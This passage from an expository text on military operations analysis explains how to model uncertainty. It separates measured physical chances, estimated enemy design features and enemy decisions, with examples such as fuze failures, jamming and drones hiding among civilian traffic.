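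The same calculation is much better justified when testers fire 1,000 fuzes, because they can fire them all in a month and choose the sample themselves, and the results do not change how the remaining fuzes behave.

### Dividing the uncertainty

The evidence for different parts of a model is so uneven that they need different treatment. A reasonable rule is:

| Part of the model | Examples | Treatment |
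|---|---|---|
| Physical chance with plenty of measurements | fuze failures, cloud cover | exact probability |
| Features of the enemy's design, estimated from intelligence | radar range, missile speed | range, with the worst value in it |
| Decisions under the enemy's control | which route to prepare against, when to jam | free choice, with no probability |

A design belongs in the middle row because the enemy can conceal it but can't change it during an engagement. Analysts can use photographs of a radar's antenna as evidence of its range, and a captured radar may later show whether they were right. If the uncertainty is between distinct designs, such as a battery with or without a second launcher, separate enemy types describe it better than a range of values does.

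The rule has exceptions. Some physical chances depend on what the enemy does, as Excalibur's success rate did, and need a separate figure for each enemy action. Averaging Excalibur's rates with and without jamming would give 38 per cent, which describes neither situation. Physical chances that testers have measured only a few times also need a range.

Modelers can leave out an enemy decision if the enemy lacks the equipment or the time to carry it out. Some other decisions are now automated. A missile with fixed guidance software follows the same rules on every flight, so engineers who have captured one can measure its responses as they would a fuze's, though a software update could make those measurements out of date.

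Neutral parties are another exception. Civilian pilots and ships' crews don't make decisions to defeat the weapon, so traffic records can support probabilities for what they do. The records no longer support those probabilities if the enemy hides among civilian traffic, because a commander can deliberately fly a military drone along an airliner's usual route to look like an airliner.
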